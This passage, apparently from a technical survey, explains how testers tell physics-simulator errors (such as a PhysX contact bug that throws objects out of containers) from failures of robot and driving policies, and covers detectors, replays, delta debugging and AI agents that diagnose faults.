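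A test on the G1 changed both the engine and the robot, and exposed an error in the scoring. The MuJoCo humanoid earned a bonus for staying upright whenever its torso was at least 1.1 metres high. The G1 stands only 0.793 metres high, so it never earned the bonus. After the researchers corrected the threshold, the G1 earned the bonus 94% of the time, but the new reward still made no significant difference to smoothness.

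### What to match before comparing engines

Testers can check most of the set-up without running the policy.

| What to match | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Masses, joint limits and rotor inertia | Read the values back from each engine after loading the robot, because defaults may have replaced them |
| Collision shapes and self-collision | List which parts can touch, then move two limbs into each other |
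| Friction and contact stiffness | Put a block on a slope and tilt it; with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it should start to slide at about 27 degrees |
| Motors | Lift the robot off the ground, give one joint the same target in both engines and compare its path |
| Time step and substeps | Halve the physics step in each engine; if the result changes noticeably, the step is too long |
| Control rate and delays | Count the policy's decisions per simulated second and measure how late each command takes effect |
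| Observations | Put the robot in the same pose and compare every number and image that the policy receives |
| Commands | Send one movement command and measure how far the robot moves |
| Starting states, random changes and scoring | Give both scoring programs the same recorded run, including a fall |

The observation check catches errors that look like differences in physics. For example, the joints of the 270-gram robot can turn all the way round, so for the same pose one engine may give an angle of 179 degrees and another −181 degrees. Flores Alvarez and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy the sine and cosine of each angle.

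After these checks, testers can compare the engines over one control step, then over a fixed sequence of commands, and finally in repeated runs with the policy in control. If the engines differ after one step, the policy's reactions cannot be the cause. If they agree under fixed commands but differ when the policy is in control, testers can first inspect the observations, then look for small differences that feedback may have amplified.

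Testers should choose the contact settings by testing simple objects, such as the block on the slope, and fix those settings before running the policy. If they keep adjusting friction until the policy succeeds in both engines, they remove the difference they wanted to measure. When a setting has no equivalent in the other engine, testers can vary it within a plausible range and report whether the result changes.

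## How can a simulator's error be told from a robot policy's failure?

Comparing physics engines can show that the physics affects a policy's success rate, but not whether the physics caused a particular run to fail. SimuGuard, the tool that Zhou and colleagues used to explain the can thrown out of its basket, examines individual runs. It records a run at every physics step, looks for motion that neither the robot nor gravity can explain, repeats the run exactly, and then repeats it with one setting changed.

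The can was part of a task in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. The policy was LingBot-VA, which predicts future video together with its actions. The simulated can weighs 10 grams, and at 22 metres per second it had gained 2.4 joules of energy, enough to throw it about 24 metres straight up. The benchmark's check would not have explained the failure, because it covers only where the objects end up. A video would not have explained it either, because the can jumped between two camera frames.

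### How SimuGuard finds suspicious motion

SimuGuard attaches to the function that advances the physics by one step. Before each step, it stores the commands to the robot's joints. After the step, it stores the position and velocity of every object, which objects touch, and the depth of their overlap as calculated by the engine. In a comparison of 59 object paths, each path was identical with recording on and off.

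The detector then checks for ejections, in which an object leaves a contact faster than the robot or gravity could have moved it. An event must pass three stages.

| Stage | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden motion | Within 40 ms of touching something, the object exceeds 0.5 m/s, and its velocity jumps by 0.35 m/s or more in a single 4 ms step. It must then cover 4 cm or more in the next 240 ms, and either lose all contact for at least 16 ms or keep colliding violently with its container. | Find candidates |
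| Gravity | Its peak speed in the next 0.1 s is more than 1.5 times the free-fall speed for the height it dropped. | Remove ordinary falls |
| Carrier | Its peak speed is at least 1.5 times that of any body that touched both the object and the robot just before. | Remove objects that the robot moves indirectly, such as bread in a basket that it pushes |

An object that falls from rest through a height Δz reaches a speed of √(2gΔz). A bottle that falls 20 centimetres into a bin reaches about 2 metres per second, so the detector flags it only above 3 metres per second. In a task with bottles and a dustbin, this gravity stage removed all 20 false alarms.

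Five robotics engineers checked the detector on the can task. They watched 60 clips without knowing which ones it had flagged, and judged 37 of the 40 flagged events physically implausible. They found nothing implausible in the other 20 clips, which showed fast but ordinary motion.

### Repeating a run exactly

A replay rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded joint commands, starting at the first step. The policy does not run, so it cannot react differently.

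The replay has to start at the beginning, although the can was ejected only after about 11,000 steps. PhysX carries information about contacts from one step to the next, and NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* explains that a saved state omits it. When Zhou and colleagues restored a saved state while objects were touching, the objects drifted millimetres to centimetres from their recorded paths.

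Accurate replay also depends on values outside the physics. RoboTwin's success check depends partly on how far the robot was told to open its gripper. In one test, replays that did not restore this value reproduced only 7 of 12 outcomes. LIBERO's code changes the solver's starting guess before each step. All 400 replays that used the recorded guesses matched exactly, while none of the 33 replays without them did.

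A rerun is a replay with one setting changed. The first reruns changed the setting from the first step, but this affected the whole run and so also turned failures without any ejection into successes. Later reruns therefore changed it only 0.1 seconds before the first ejection. The table shows the results for the can task, where LingBot-VA had 37 runs with an ejection, 21 of which had failed.

| Change | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can, all 37 runs |
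|---|---|---|
| Contact offset of 1 mm instead of 10 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.9 m/s |
| Overlapping objects separate at no more than 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.4 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.7 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.2 m/s |

With more solver iterations, more than half of the failures became successes even though the can still flew off at high speed. The policy also succeeded in 10 of the 21 runs when the researchers gave it control one second before the ejection and left the physics unchanged. A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the changed setting caused the failure. The can's speed is better evidence, and it points to the contact offset and the separation speed.

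### A false overlap of two centimetres

The contact offset determines how early the engine starts calculating a contact. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, PhysX does so once the gap between two shapes is smaller than the sum of their offsets. In RoboTwin, that sum is 20 millimetres. This is normally harmless because the engine also calculates that a gap remains.

PhysX builds the can from 22 convex pieces and the basket from 54. It finds the closest points of two pieces with GJK, an algorithm that narrows the search through a series of points, lines and triangles. If the corners of a triangle *abc* lie almost on a line, GJK drops the triangle and continues with one of its sides. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, drops a triangle when

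|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the rule rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, whatever its shape. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres already fails. The basket's thin wall consists of pieces about that size, which leads to the following error:

1. GJK rejects a valid triangle, stops early and returns points that are not the closest.
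2. PhysX uses these points to choose the two faces that might touch, and may choose one on the wrong side of a piece.
3. It measures the distance to that face and reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap.
4. The solver removes the whole overlap in one step.

In the recorded run, PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 millimetres between the two pieces, which were 21 millimetres apart. Over 99 ejections in the can task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres. To remove an overlap of that size in four milliseconds, the can must move at 5.4 metres per second, and its velocity changed by a median of 4.4 metres per second. The same calculation gives 6.9 metres per second for the recorded run, less than a third of the actual speed, so the speed does not depend only on the depth of the overlap.

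Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation outside the simulator. They gave PhysX's contact code the recorded positions of 20 false contacts and four real ones, and it reported all 24. With the new threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶ from version 5.4.0, it reported only the four real ones. That threshold rejects a right triangle with equal short sides only if those sides are shorter than about a third of a millimetre.

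They then changed only this constant in a copy of the simulator and ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use no learned policy. The number of runs with an ejection fell from 18 to 1 out of 60 in the can task, and from 6 to 0 in a task that stacks three bowls.

So NVIDIA had already corrected the threshold in a newer version, but the simulator under RoboTwin still used the old one. An earlier bug report for the Unity game engine, *Physics.ComputePenetration() "ghost" collisions between box collider and convex mesh collider*, describes a similar symptom. Unity's developers attributed the false collisions, which occurred in the engine's 2017 versions, to an accuracy problem in PhysX's GJK code. It is unclear whether this was the same problem.

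### Why the can flew instead of sliding

The false overlap was a programming error, but PhysX is known to remove overlaps in one step. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that objects that overlap when created may "explode" for this reason, and recommends limiting the speed at which they separate.

To compare how the physics engines PhysX and MuJoCo remove an overlap, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket at 300 positions, without a robot. The can overlapped the basket by at least 5 millimetres in 288 of them. Both engines used the same shapes, masses and time step. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres.

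| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Typical exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.8 m/s |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.1 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.6 m/s |
| MuJoCo, faster correction | 42% | 2.0 m/s |

In a smaller test, a can pushed 20 millimetres into the basket's floor left at 4.2 metres per second in PhysX and at about 1 metre per second in both MuJoCo and Bullet, a third engine. Raising Bullet's error correction setting increased the can's speed there to 10.2 metres per second, so changing one setting can make an engine eject objects violently instead of gently.

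The overlaps in these tests were real, so the results do not show that MuJoCo avoids reporting false overlaps. In one LIBERO run, MuJoCo calculated that a mug had sunk 243 millimetres into a microwave's plate, while its own distance function gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug shot out of the gripper and the run failed.

The repaired threshold does not prevent every ejection in PhysX either. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and actually sank 32 millimetres into it. The light cube flew off at 63 metres per second with both the old and the repaired threshold.

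### What is the policy's true score?

LingBot-VA's ejections were concentrated in five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers. It ran 260 episodes of these tasks and succeeded in 216. The detector flagged 40 of the 44 failures and 19 of the successes. An episode can succeed despite an ejection because a can that is thrown out sometimes lands back in the basket.

Zhou and colleagues replayed each flagged episode, limiting the ejected object's separation speed to 1 metre per second from 0.1 seconds before the ejection to 0.2 seconds after it. This turned 21 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. Several different scores can be calculated from these counts.

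| Score | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 216 / 260 | 83.1% | Every ejection is the policy's fault |
| Replay | (216 + 21 − 10) / 260 | 87.3% | The policy would have acted the same way without the ejection |
| Flagged episodes dropped | (216 − 19) / (260 − 59) | 98.0% | The flagged episodes were as hard as the others |
| Lower bound | (216 − 19) / 260 | 75.8% | Every flagged episode would have failed |
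| Upper bound | (216 − 19 + 59) / 260 | 98.5% | Every flagged episode would have succeeded |

The bounds hold only if the detector found every episode whose outcome an ejection could have changed.

The replay score's assumption is doubtful, because a policy that sees the can fly away may react to it. The replay repeats those reactions even though the can now stays in the basket, which may explain some of the successes that became failures. The score also depends on how the limit is applied. If it covers every object until the end of the episode, 32 failures become successes and 9 successes become failures, which gives a score of 91.9%.

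The limit did not simply make the tasks easier. When Zhou and colleagues applied it briefly to 133 episodes without an ejection, no outcome changed. When they left it on for full reruns from the same starting positions, LingBot-VA's success rate across the five tasks rose from 81.8% to 87.1%, but its rate on one of the basket tasks fell from 90% to 50%.

Repairing the engine avoids these assumptions. In new runs, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes with the repaired engine and 89 of 100 with the original (p = 0.02). Episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to 0. Part of the gain may come from different starting positions, because RoboTwin skips positions where its scripted demonstration fails, and the repair changes which positions are skipped. The two sets of runs shared 83 starting positions. The policy succeeded only with the repaired engine on eight of them and only with the original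 on two, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

A larger test with a second policy, HyVLA, supports the result. With the repair, HyVLA's successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300, and its episodes with an ejection fell from 40 to 1. On 39 other RoboTwin tasks, the repair made almost no difference to LingBot-VA, with 719 successes out of 780 compared with 721.

Zhou and colleagues use the replay score as their best estimate, but the score after dropping the flagged episodes was closer to the score on the repaired engine. LingBot-VA scored 98% on the repaired engine, compared with 98.0% after dropping those episodes and 87.3% with replay. HyVLA scored 97% on the repaired engine, compared with 95.6% after dropping them and 91.0% with replay. The runs on the repaired engine gave each task equal weight, but this explains little of the gap for LingBot-VA, whose replay score rises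 only to 89% when its earlier results are weighted the same way. Replay therefore seems more useful for finding out whether an ejection decided the outcome of a recorded run than for estimating a policy's success rate.

Dropping episodes worked here because the policy could nearly always complete them once the engine was fixed. If ejections happened mainly when the policy handled objects clumsily, dropping those episodes would inflate the score.

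The repair can also change which policy looks best. In the original engine, HyVLA succeeded 90 times out of 100 and LingBot-VA 89 times. In the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded 94 times and LingBot-VA 98 times. Across five policies, the rank correlation between simulated and real-robot results rose from 0.40 with the original engine to 0.97 with the repaired one.

That improvement is fragile because it depends partly on a difference of one success between two policies, HyVLA with 94 and LingBot-VLA with 95. If HyVLA's 200 additional runs were included, its success rate would be 97%, putting it ahead of LingBot-VLA. But on the robot HyVLA was slightly behind, with 20 successes out of 30 compared with LingBot-VLA's 21.

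### How much this matters on other benchmarks

Ejections change the scores of whole benchmarks much less than those of the five container tasks.

| Benchmark | Engine | Policy | Episodes | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, all 50 tasks | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 2,060 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| RoboLab | PhysX | π0.5 | 2,400 | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| RoboLab | PhysX | GR00T N1.7 | 2,400 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
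| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 300 | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| LIBERO | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 400 | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The researchers also tested eight policies on seven tasks from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. No score changed by more than one percentage point, partly because most of these policies rarely succeed, and removing an ejection does not help a policy that would have failed anyway.

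The detector is also much less reliable outside RoboTwin. One researcher checked flagged episodes and found a real simulator error in only 26% of those from RoboLab and 30% of those from RoboDojo. The corrected RoboLab scores therefore rely on this review. Many false alarms came from a shelf rack sliding on a table and from objects dropping at the start of an episode.

The reviewer found only one missed error in 200 unflagged episodes, but the miss rate for π0.5 on RoboLab could still be as high as 10%. That would mean about 200 missed errors, twice the estimated 100 that the detector found.

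A simpler rule, a threshold on top speed, may do nearly as well as SimuGuard. On RoboLab, it reached an F1 score of 41%, compared with SimuGuard's 39%, but the researchers tuned the threshold on the same labels they used to test it. When both methods flagged the same number of episodes, SimuGuard found 84% of the real errors and the speed rule found 65%.

PhysX also reports false contacts with thin walls when it runs on a GPU, as it does in RoboDojo. In two cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, the false contact disappeared when they ran the physics on a CPU. The repaired threshold is not involved, and they have not yet found the fault in the code.

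They also found objects in RoboLab that stayed attached to an open gripper or passed through it. A separate rule flags an object that touches only the fingers half a second after the gripper opens and then moves at least 10 centimetres with them. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The error was real in 10 of the 20 clips they checked.

### Other ways to detect wrong physics

Testers can find some simulator errors before a policy runs. *SceneSmith* (2026), a system that generates indoor scenes, counts the objects that overlap by more than 1 millimetre and then simulates the scene for five seconds to see whether anything moves. Such a check would have revealed a problem in LIBERO, where 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects up to 38 millimetres inside the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushes the objects out before the policy acts, and π0.5 did no worse from these states than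 from the others. A check of the starting scene cannot detect a false contact that appears later, as in the can task.

Fuzzing tests the physics engine with large numbers of generated inputs. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) checked four engines against physical laws and, in about 20 days, found 5,932 inputs that produced wrong results. One of its rules is that two different starting states must not lead to the same final state under the same forces. This rule applies only without friction, because two boxes that start at different points and speeds can slide to a stop in the same place. It therefore cannot test a gripper holding a can, which depends on friction. It also does not show whether an engine error affects a benchmark score.

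Physics errors can also be detected from video, without access to the engine, but less precisely. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 clips from games, half of them with a physics error. The best method tested, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

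Learned world models generate video of a robot instead of calculating physics, so they have no contact record to inspect. *RoboProbe* (2026) tracks objects and uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot touched each one before the object moved. *WorldPhy* (2026) gives pass or fail scores for errors such as objects passing through each other or following a gripper after release. These methods can detect motion that looks wrong, but a learned world model has no solver setting to change in a rerun.

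Correct physics does not guarantee a meaningful score either. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five benchmarks for other weaknesses, including tasks that a policy can solve with a shortcut and statistically insignificant score differences. LIBERO failed several of their checks, although ejections barely affect its scores.

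## How is the cause of a failure found when the run cannot be replayed exactly?

SimuGuard could replay robot runs exactly because it recorded every joint command and replayed the commands without running the policy. A full driving system can rarely be replayed exactly, because its programs exchange messages in real time and receive slightly different inputs in every rerun. Developers then have to find the cause of a failure by comparing many similar runs.

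Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide debugging into three tasks: locating a fault, explaining how it leads to the failure, and repairing it. They found no earlier systematic review of debugging for driving systems, since existing reviews of testing stop once a test has revealed a failure. Their study covers systems made of separate modules and leaves out single networks that turn sensor data into driving commands, because debugging those is much like analysing any other neural network. They take their definition of locating a fault from ordinary software, where it means finding the faulty place in the program. This definition excludes errors in the simulator.

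### Why ordinary debugging methods struggle

Developers often locate a fault in ordinary software by comparing which parts of the code run in passing and failing tests. If a function runs in all 10 failing tests but in only 5 of 90 passing ones, it is a strong suspect. In a driving system, perception, planning and control run in every scenario, so this comparison makes them all equally suspect.

Examining a module's individual calls does not solve the problem, because the test oracle evaluates only the whole drive. A module that runs 20 times per second makes 6,000 decisions in a five-minute scenario, and nobody knows which of them were wrong.

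Errors also spread between modules. If perception places a parked car half a metre too far to the right, the planner may choose a path that clips it, and the control module will follow that path correctly. The control module sends the harmful command, but the fault is in perception. The autonomous vehicle's new position then changes the next image, so the first error may lead to further perception errors.

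Reruns vary, so if a developer changes a line of code and the next run passes, the change may not be the reason. Shaw and colleagues discuss a method in which a developer checks the result of each step of a program and traces wrong results back to their source. They point out that a driving system would produce too many steps for a person to check, and that the method assumes each step gives the same result when repeated.

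### Shortening a scenario that fails only sometimes

Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test as long as the failure persists. Valle and colleagues illustrate it with a small rover that leaves its circuit at waypoint 17 of 20. The tool first removes the waypoints after the failure. It then starts the rover at waypoint 9, with the position and heading from the original run, and the rover still leaves the circuit. The rover also fails when it starts at waypoint 13, but not at 15, so the tool chooses 14 as the starting point. This leaves the developer four waypoints to examine.

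The usual version of this method runs each shortened test once. Valle and colleagues replace the single run with a statistical check:

1. Run the original test 30 times, group similar failures, and choose the largest group as the target.
2. Cut the test and run the shortened version 30 times.
3. Compare how often the target failure occurs. The odds of failure in the original, divided by the odds in the shortened test, must not exceed 1.68.
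4. Compare the failures themselves, for example where the rover left the circuit. A statistical test must find no significant difference.
5. If both conditions hold, cut further. Otherwise, put part of the test back.

Suppose the original test fails in 15 of 30 runs, and the shortened test must fail in at least 12 of 30. If the shortened test's true failure rate is still 50%, it has a 10% chance of failing fewer than 12 times, and the tool wrongly puts something back. If its true rate has fallen to 30%, it still has a 16% chance of failing at least 12 times. The fourth step is weak when failures are rare, because a comparison based on few observations can easily miss a real difference.

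Running each shortened test thirty times takes a long time, so a faster variant runs it once and continues provisionally if a similar failure occurs. It does the full check if the failure does not recur, and again before it returns a result. If a check fails, it goes back to an earlier version of the test. It was significantly faster in six of 14 scenarios. Another variant tries starting the test at moments when the system is at rest, such as when all the lifts in a building are standing still.

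The table shows the results of this last variant with 30 runs per check, averaged over five reductions of each scenario.

| System | Source of the variation | Reduction in time to failure | Runs of the shortened test that reproduce the failure | Time per reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift dispatcher, six full-day passenger profiles | Randomised optimiser | 83% to 96% | 95% to 100% | 1.7 to 3.6 hours |
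| Leo Rover, three circuits | Simulator, image processing and message delays | 60% to 84% | 93% to 100% | 3.3 to 6.8 hours |
| GR00T N1.7 robot policy, three long tasks | Random noise in the policy | 93% | 75% to 99% | 5 to 10 minutes |

Using fewer runs per check can make the result less reliable. On one rover circuit, tests shortened with 10 runs per check reproduced the failure 56% of the time, compared with 100% for 30 runs. Using 40 runs took the longest in every scenario and didn't consistently improve the results.

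Valle and colleagues suggest that shortened tests fail more reliably because they leave less time for unrelated random events. A less favourable explanation is that a run starting just before the failure may start in a state from which the system can no longer recover. The shortened test then reproduces the end of the failure but leaves out its cause. The robot results call for particular caution because a 93.06% reduction keeps only 50 of 720 steps, which was the tool's lower limit. If the policy had only those 50 steps to complete the task, it would often fail regardless of what had gone wrong earlier.

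Repeating the reduction can also produce a different shortened test. Ten reductions of the same rover circuit ended with ten different lengths, so the first remaining waypoint does not reliably mark the exact place where the problem begins.

Delta debugging shortens the failing scenario, so two simulators have less time to diverge and each rerun takes less computing time. This makes other comparisons easier, but delta debugging does not itself distinguish a simulator error from a fault in the software.

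### Changing the scene, then the software

A short scenario may still contain several vehicles and traffic lights, any of which could have triggered the failure. *ROCAS*, a tool from 2024, looks for the smallest change to the scene, and then the smallest change to the software's options, that would have prevented an accident. In one example, the open-source driving system LAV stopped in a roundabout for no good reason, with a red truck ahead of it. The tool analyses such a case in four steps:

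1. It rebuilds the accident in the simulator from the recorded positions of all road users.
2. It changes the scene, preferring objects close to and in front of the car. When it removed the truck, LAV drove on.
3. It compares the messages between modules in the accident run and the safe run, and finds the module that deviates first.
4. It changes only that module's options. The car must drive as before until shortly before the accident, since otherwise a car that never moves would count as a solution.

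LAV uses a neural network to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and it brakes when that probability is above 0.1. The truck looked a little like a red traffic light, and the network gave a probability of about 0.2, so the car stopped. When the threshold was 0.5, it no longer stopped.

The third step has to separate meaningful differences from ordinary variation between runs. The tool scores two messages by the share of their fields that differ, averaged level by level. If two planning messages have the same lane number but half of the path differs, the score is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The tool treats differences in the first few seconds as normal variation and looks for a sudden jump in the score. It then traces the jumps back from the control module to the earliest module that could have caused them.

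This score counts a difference of a millimetre the same as one of ten metres. Osikowicz and colleagues found that almost all their CARLA scenarios diverged within the first three observations. A message full of decimal numbers could then score close to the maximum from the start, so its score could rise only slightly after that.

The researchers tested the tool on 144 known accidents of 12 types in Apollo and LAV. It found the responsible option for ten types. The other two occurred because the systems lacked certain functions, such as a way for a stationary car to avoid being hit from the side. Restricting the search to one module excluded about 86% of the 1,114 options the researchers counted in Apollo. Without this restriction, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

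If changing an option prevents an accident, the original setting was not necessarily wrong. In another type of accident, LAV stopped because it had recognised the wrong traffic light. The tool raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so that this check would make LAV brake only if the network was more than 90% sure. The new settings did better than the old ones when the researchers tested them in 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, but those runs may have contained few lights at which the car should have stopped. The researchers state that a person still has to inspect how the software uses the option.

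The tool never changes the simulator. If CARLA had rendered the truck in an unrealistically bright red, removing the truck or raising the threshold would still have prevented the stop, and the tool would have reported the threshold as the cause. Running the same scene in a second simulator, or with different rendering, would test whether the rendering caused the stop.

### Estimating the effect of a setting from many runs

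The simplest way to test whether a simulator setting affects failures in general is to run the same scenarios with both values of the setting. This is harder if an unrecorded factor also varies between runs, such as the number of pedestrians that CARLA successfully places.

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* describes a method in which testers first draw a diagram with an arrow wherever one quantity may influence another. The diagram shows which quantities the statistical analysis must take into account. For hidden quantities, the researchers use an instrument, which is a recorded quantity that influences the supposed cause and can affect the result only through that cause.

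They applied this to the question of whether a newer version of CARLA needs more computing time for each simulated second. Heavy traffic complicates the comparison because it makes a drive last longer and also makes each second harder to compute. The researchers used route length as the instrument, assuming that a longer route takes more computing time only because the drive lasts longer. The computing time per simulated second is then

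(effect of route length on computing time) / (effect of route length on simulated time).

For example, if each extra 100 metres adds 10 seconds of simulated driving and 45 seconds of computing, the answer is 4.5.

With the driving model TCP, the instrument gave an estimate of 4.5 seconds for version 0.9.10.1 and 6.8 for version 0.9.11. The researchers then changed the code to count the vehicles and pedestrians, adjusted for them directly, and got 4.5 and 6.7. The instrument's answer was usable here, but the hidden traffic had hardly distorted the result, and an analysis that ignored the traffic came even closer to the directly adjusted figures. Across all the drivers and versions tested, that analysis had a median error of 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.31 for the instrument.

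Interactions between quantities mattered more. CARLA's public benchmark multiplies a car's score by a penalty factor for each infraction and also lowers the score if the car leaves its lane. When the researchers did not account for lane departures, the factor for hitting a fixed object appeared to be 0.54 for one driver, although CARLA had correctly applied 0.65.

The study also revealed an error in the test set-up. When the researchers replaced the usual Lincoln with a much smaller BMW Isetta, the average penalty factor (1 without an infraction, 0.7 for running a red light) fell by about 0.11 for two driving models trained only with the Lincoln. It did not fall for two drivers that receive the true positions of other road users, and for one of them it rose by 0.013. Some scenarios started the car where it was already committing an infraction, for example just in front of a red light, and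 this happened less often with the smaller BMW. Some of the Lincoln's infractions therefore came from its starting positions.

Because these results are averages, they cannot show whether a particular collision in the BMW would also have happened in the Lincoln. They are more useful for choosing which settings to examine than for explaining a single failure.

### AI agents that diagnose faults

AI agents can now find many faults in robot software, but they are less reliable when they have to infer the cause from behaviour alone. In *ROBODX*, Dan (2026) put one or two known faults into the navigation software of a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one part of the benchmark, the agent cannot see the code. It receives a list of possible causes, chooses measurements within a limited budget, and names the cause. In the example Dan describes in full, the list has 12 entries, including single and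 paired software faults, faults of the simulated robot (such as wheels 10% smaller than configured), and "no fault".

Claude Opus 5.5 named the cause in 32 of 44 tasks with one fault, but in only 10 of 50 with two. Dan then gave four models the same measurements, chosen so that they pointed to the true cause wherever possible. In a second version, the models also received the measurements that the simulator would produce under each possible cause.

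| Model | Correct with the robot's measurements only | Correct with simulated results for each cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 of 94 | 94 of 94 |
| GPT 6.1 | 36 of 94 | 93 of 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 94 | 93 of 94 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 of 94 | 89 of 94 |

The second version is easy, because the model only has to find the matching row in a table. The comparison still shows that the measurements contained enough information and that the models could not work out what each cause would produce. When Opus wrote its own predictions first, it was right on 40 tasks instead of 38. When it could query the simulator about any cause, it was right on all of them. The models were not told that a cause could consist of two faults, which may also have lowered their scores on paired faults.

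The listed examples include no defects in the simulator itself. The approach also needs a simulator that gives the same result each time, because the correct cause is the one whose simulated measurements match exactly. With a flaky simulator, an agent would have to compare sets of repeated runs.

Agents that could see and edit the code did much better at making the robot drive correctly. Opus succeeded in 49 of the 50 tasks with two faults but removed both faults in only 17. Most of the faults it left behind were settings whose correct values were not in the documentation. In one example, a steering setting was ten times too low and a speed limit was missing from the code. The steering fault alone made 6 of 21 hidden test drives fail, and the two faults together made 16 fail. The missing limit alone caused no failures, so the robot passed every test once Opus had corrected the steering. A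 passing rerun after a repair therefore does not prove that the repair removed every cause.

In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied incidents with driverless mining trucks using only a short report and a recording of the vehicle's data. Several agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 analyse the recording with different methods. If the person who reported the incident suspected a cause, only one agent sees that suspicion.

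On 12 past incidents, the group of agents included the faulty file in its three highest-ranked explanations ten times, compared with eight for a single agent with the same model and tools. Their results differed on four incidents, where the group found the file in three and the single agent in one, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). The group's median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

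Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. One engineer accepted at least one of the three explanations in nine cases, and another in only four. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp because it had briefly driven slightly too fast, which switched off its search for ground it could not drive on. The person who reported the incident and the single agent both attributed the stop to the speed control. One agent in the group found the actual cause, but its explanation ranked third because the ranking favours causes that several agents suggest. Such agreement is limited evidence, since the agents use the same model and the same summary of the recording.

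Some of the company's incidents come from simulation, but the researchers tested only cases that a software change had fixed, so an agent would lose no points for never considering the simulator as a possible cause.

### An ordered procedure for one failure

These methods can be combined into a sequence of five comparisons, each of which needs repeated runs. The early comparisons need no access to the driving system's internals, and the later ones narrow the cause down to a module. None of the studies above tests the sequence as a whole.

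| Step | If the failure persists, this rules out | If it disappears or becomes much rarer, this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the scenario unchanged | A rare coincidence | A cause that produces the failure in every run |
| 2. Run it in a second simulator | An error that only the first simulator makes | A scenario that no system could pass |
| 3. Go back to the first simulator and change one setting | That setting as the only cause, within the range tested | A cause that acts whatever the value of the setting |
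| 4. Give the system the true positions of objects | Perception and simulated sensors as the only cause | A planning or control fault that causes the failure even with correct information |
| 5. Replace one module | A fault found only in that module | Inputs that would make any such module fail |

If all ten reruns fail, the true failure rate is unlikely to be below 74%. The simulator could still be at fault, because it may repeat its error every time. If the failure recurs in only some reruns, this is a good time to shorten the scenario. If it never recurs in ten reruns, its true rate could still be as high as 26%.

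Repeating the test in a second simulator requires matched scenarios, and the result is not conclusive either way. If the failure disappears, the second simulator may not expose a real weakness in the system. If the failure recurs, the two simulators may share a faulty component.

Testers with many settings to check can change half of them together. If the failure disappears, they split that half again. With 16 settings, this takes four rounds if a single setting is responsible. They should then restore the original value to check that the failure returns. A failure that disappears with a shorter time step probably came from a numerical error, but testers can't draw a similar conclusion from changing the friction unless they know its real value.

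True positions contain no detection errors and arrive sooner than a perception module's output. To separate these two effects, testers can delay the positions by the time perception normally takes. If the system still passes, the accuracy of the positions matters. If it passes only without the delay, the problem is timing.

A replacement module may prevent the failure only because it is more cautious. A planner that stops for every object would avoid hitting a pedestrian, but swapping it in wouldn't reveal what was wrong with the original. The replacement should therefore also complete scenarios that the original system passed.

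Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in nine of ten runs in CARLA and eight of ten in a second simulator. With a shorter time step in CARLA, the car still hits the pedestrian in nine runs. The number falls to one when the car is given true but delayed positions, and to none when a different detector processes the same laser scans. The original detector is then the most likely cause. If several other detectors had also missed the pedestrian, the simulated scans would be more likely to be at fault, and the next test would be to run the original detector on real scans of pedestrians.

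After a repair, testers should repeat the original scenario with small variations, since a second fault may have contributed to the failure. If the system is a single network, testers cannot replace one module or give it true positions, but they can replace the whole network, or keep the physics the same and change only how the simulator draws the images.

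## Does agreement between simulators predict what the real machine does?

Testers can treat a real vehicle or robot as one more environment, running the same system on the same task in simulation and on the machine, then counting how often the results match. Most of the comparisons so far did not include a real machine, and even the digital siblings only predicted failures in a digital twin, itself a simulator. But physical runs cannot replace simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that showing a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and that a software change can require new evidence.

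### A small car and its digital twin

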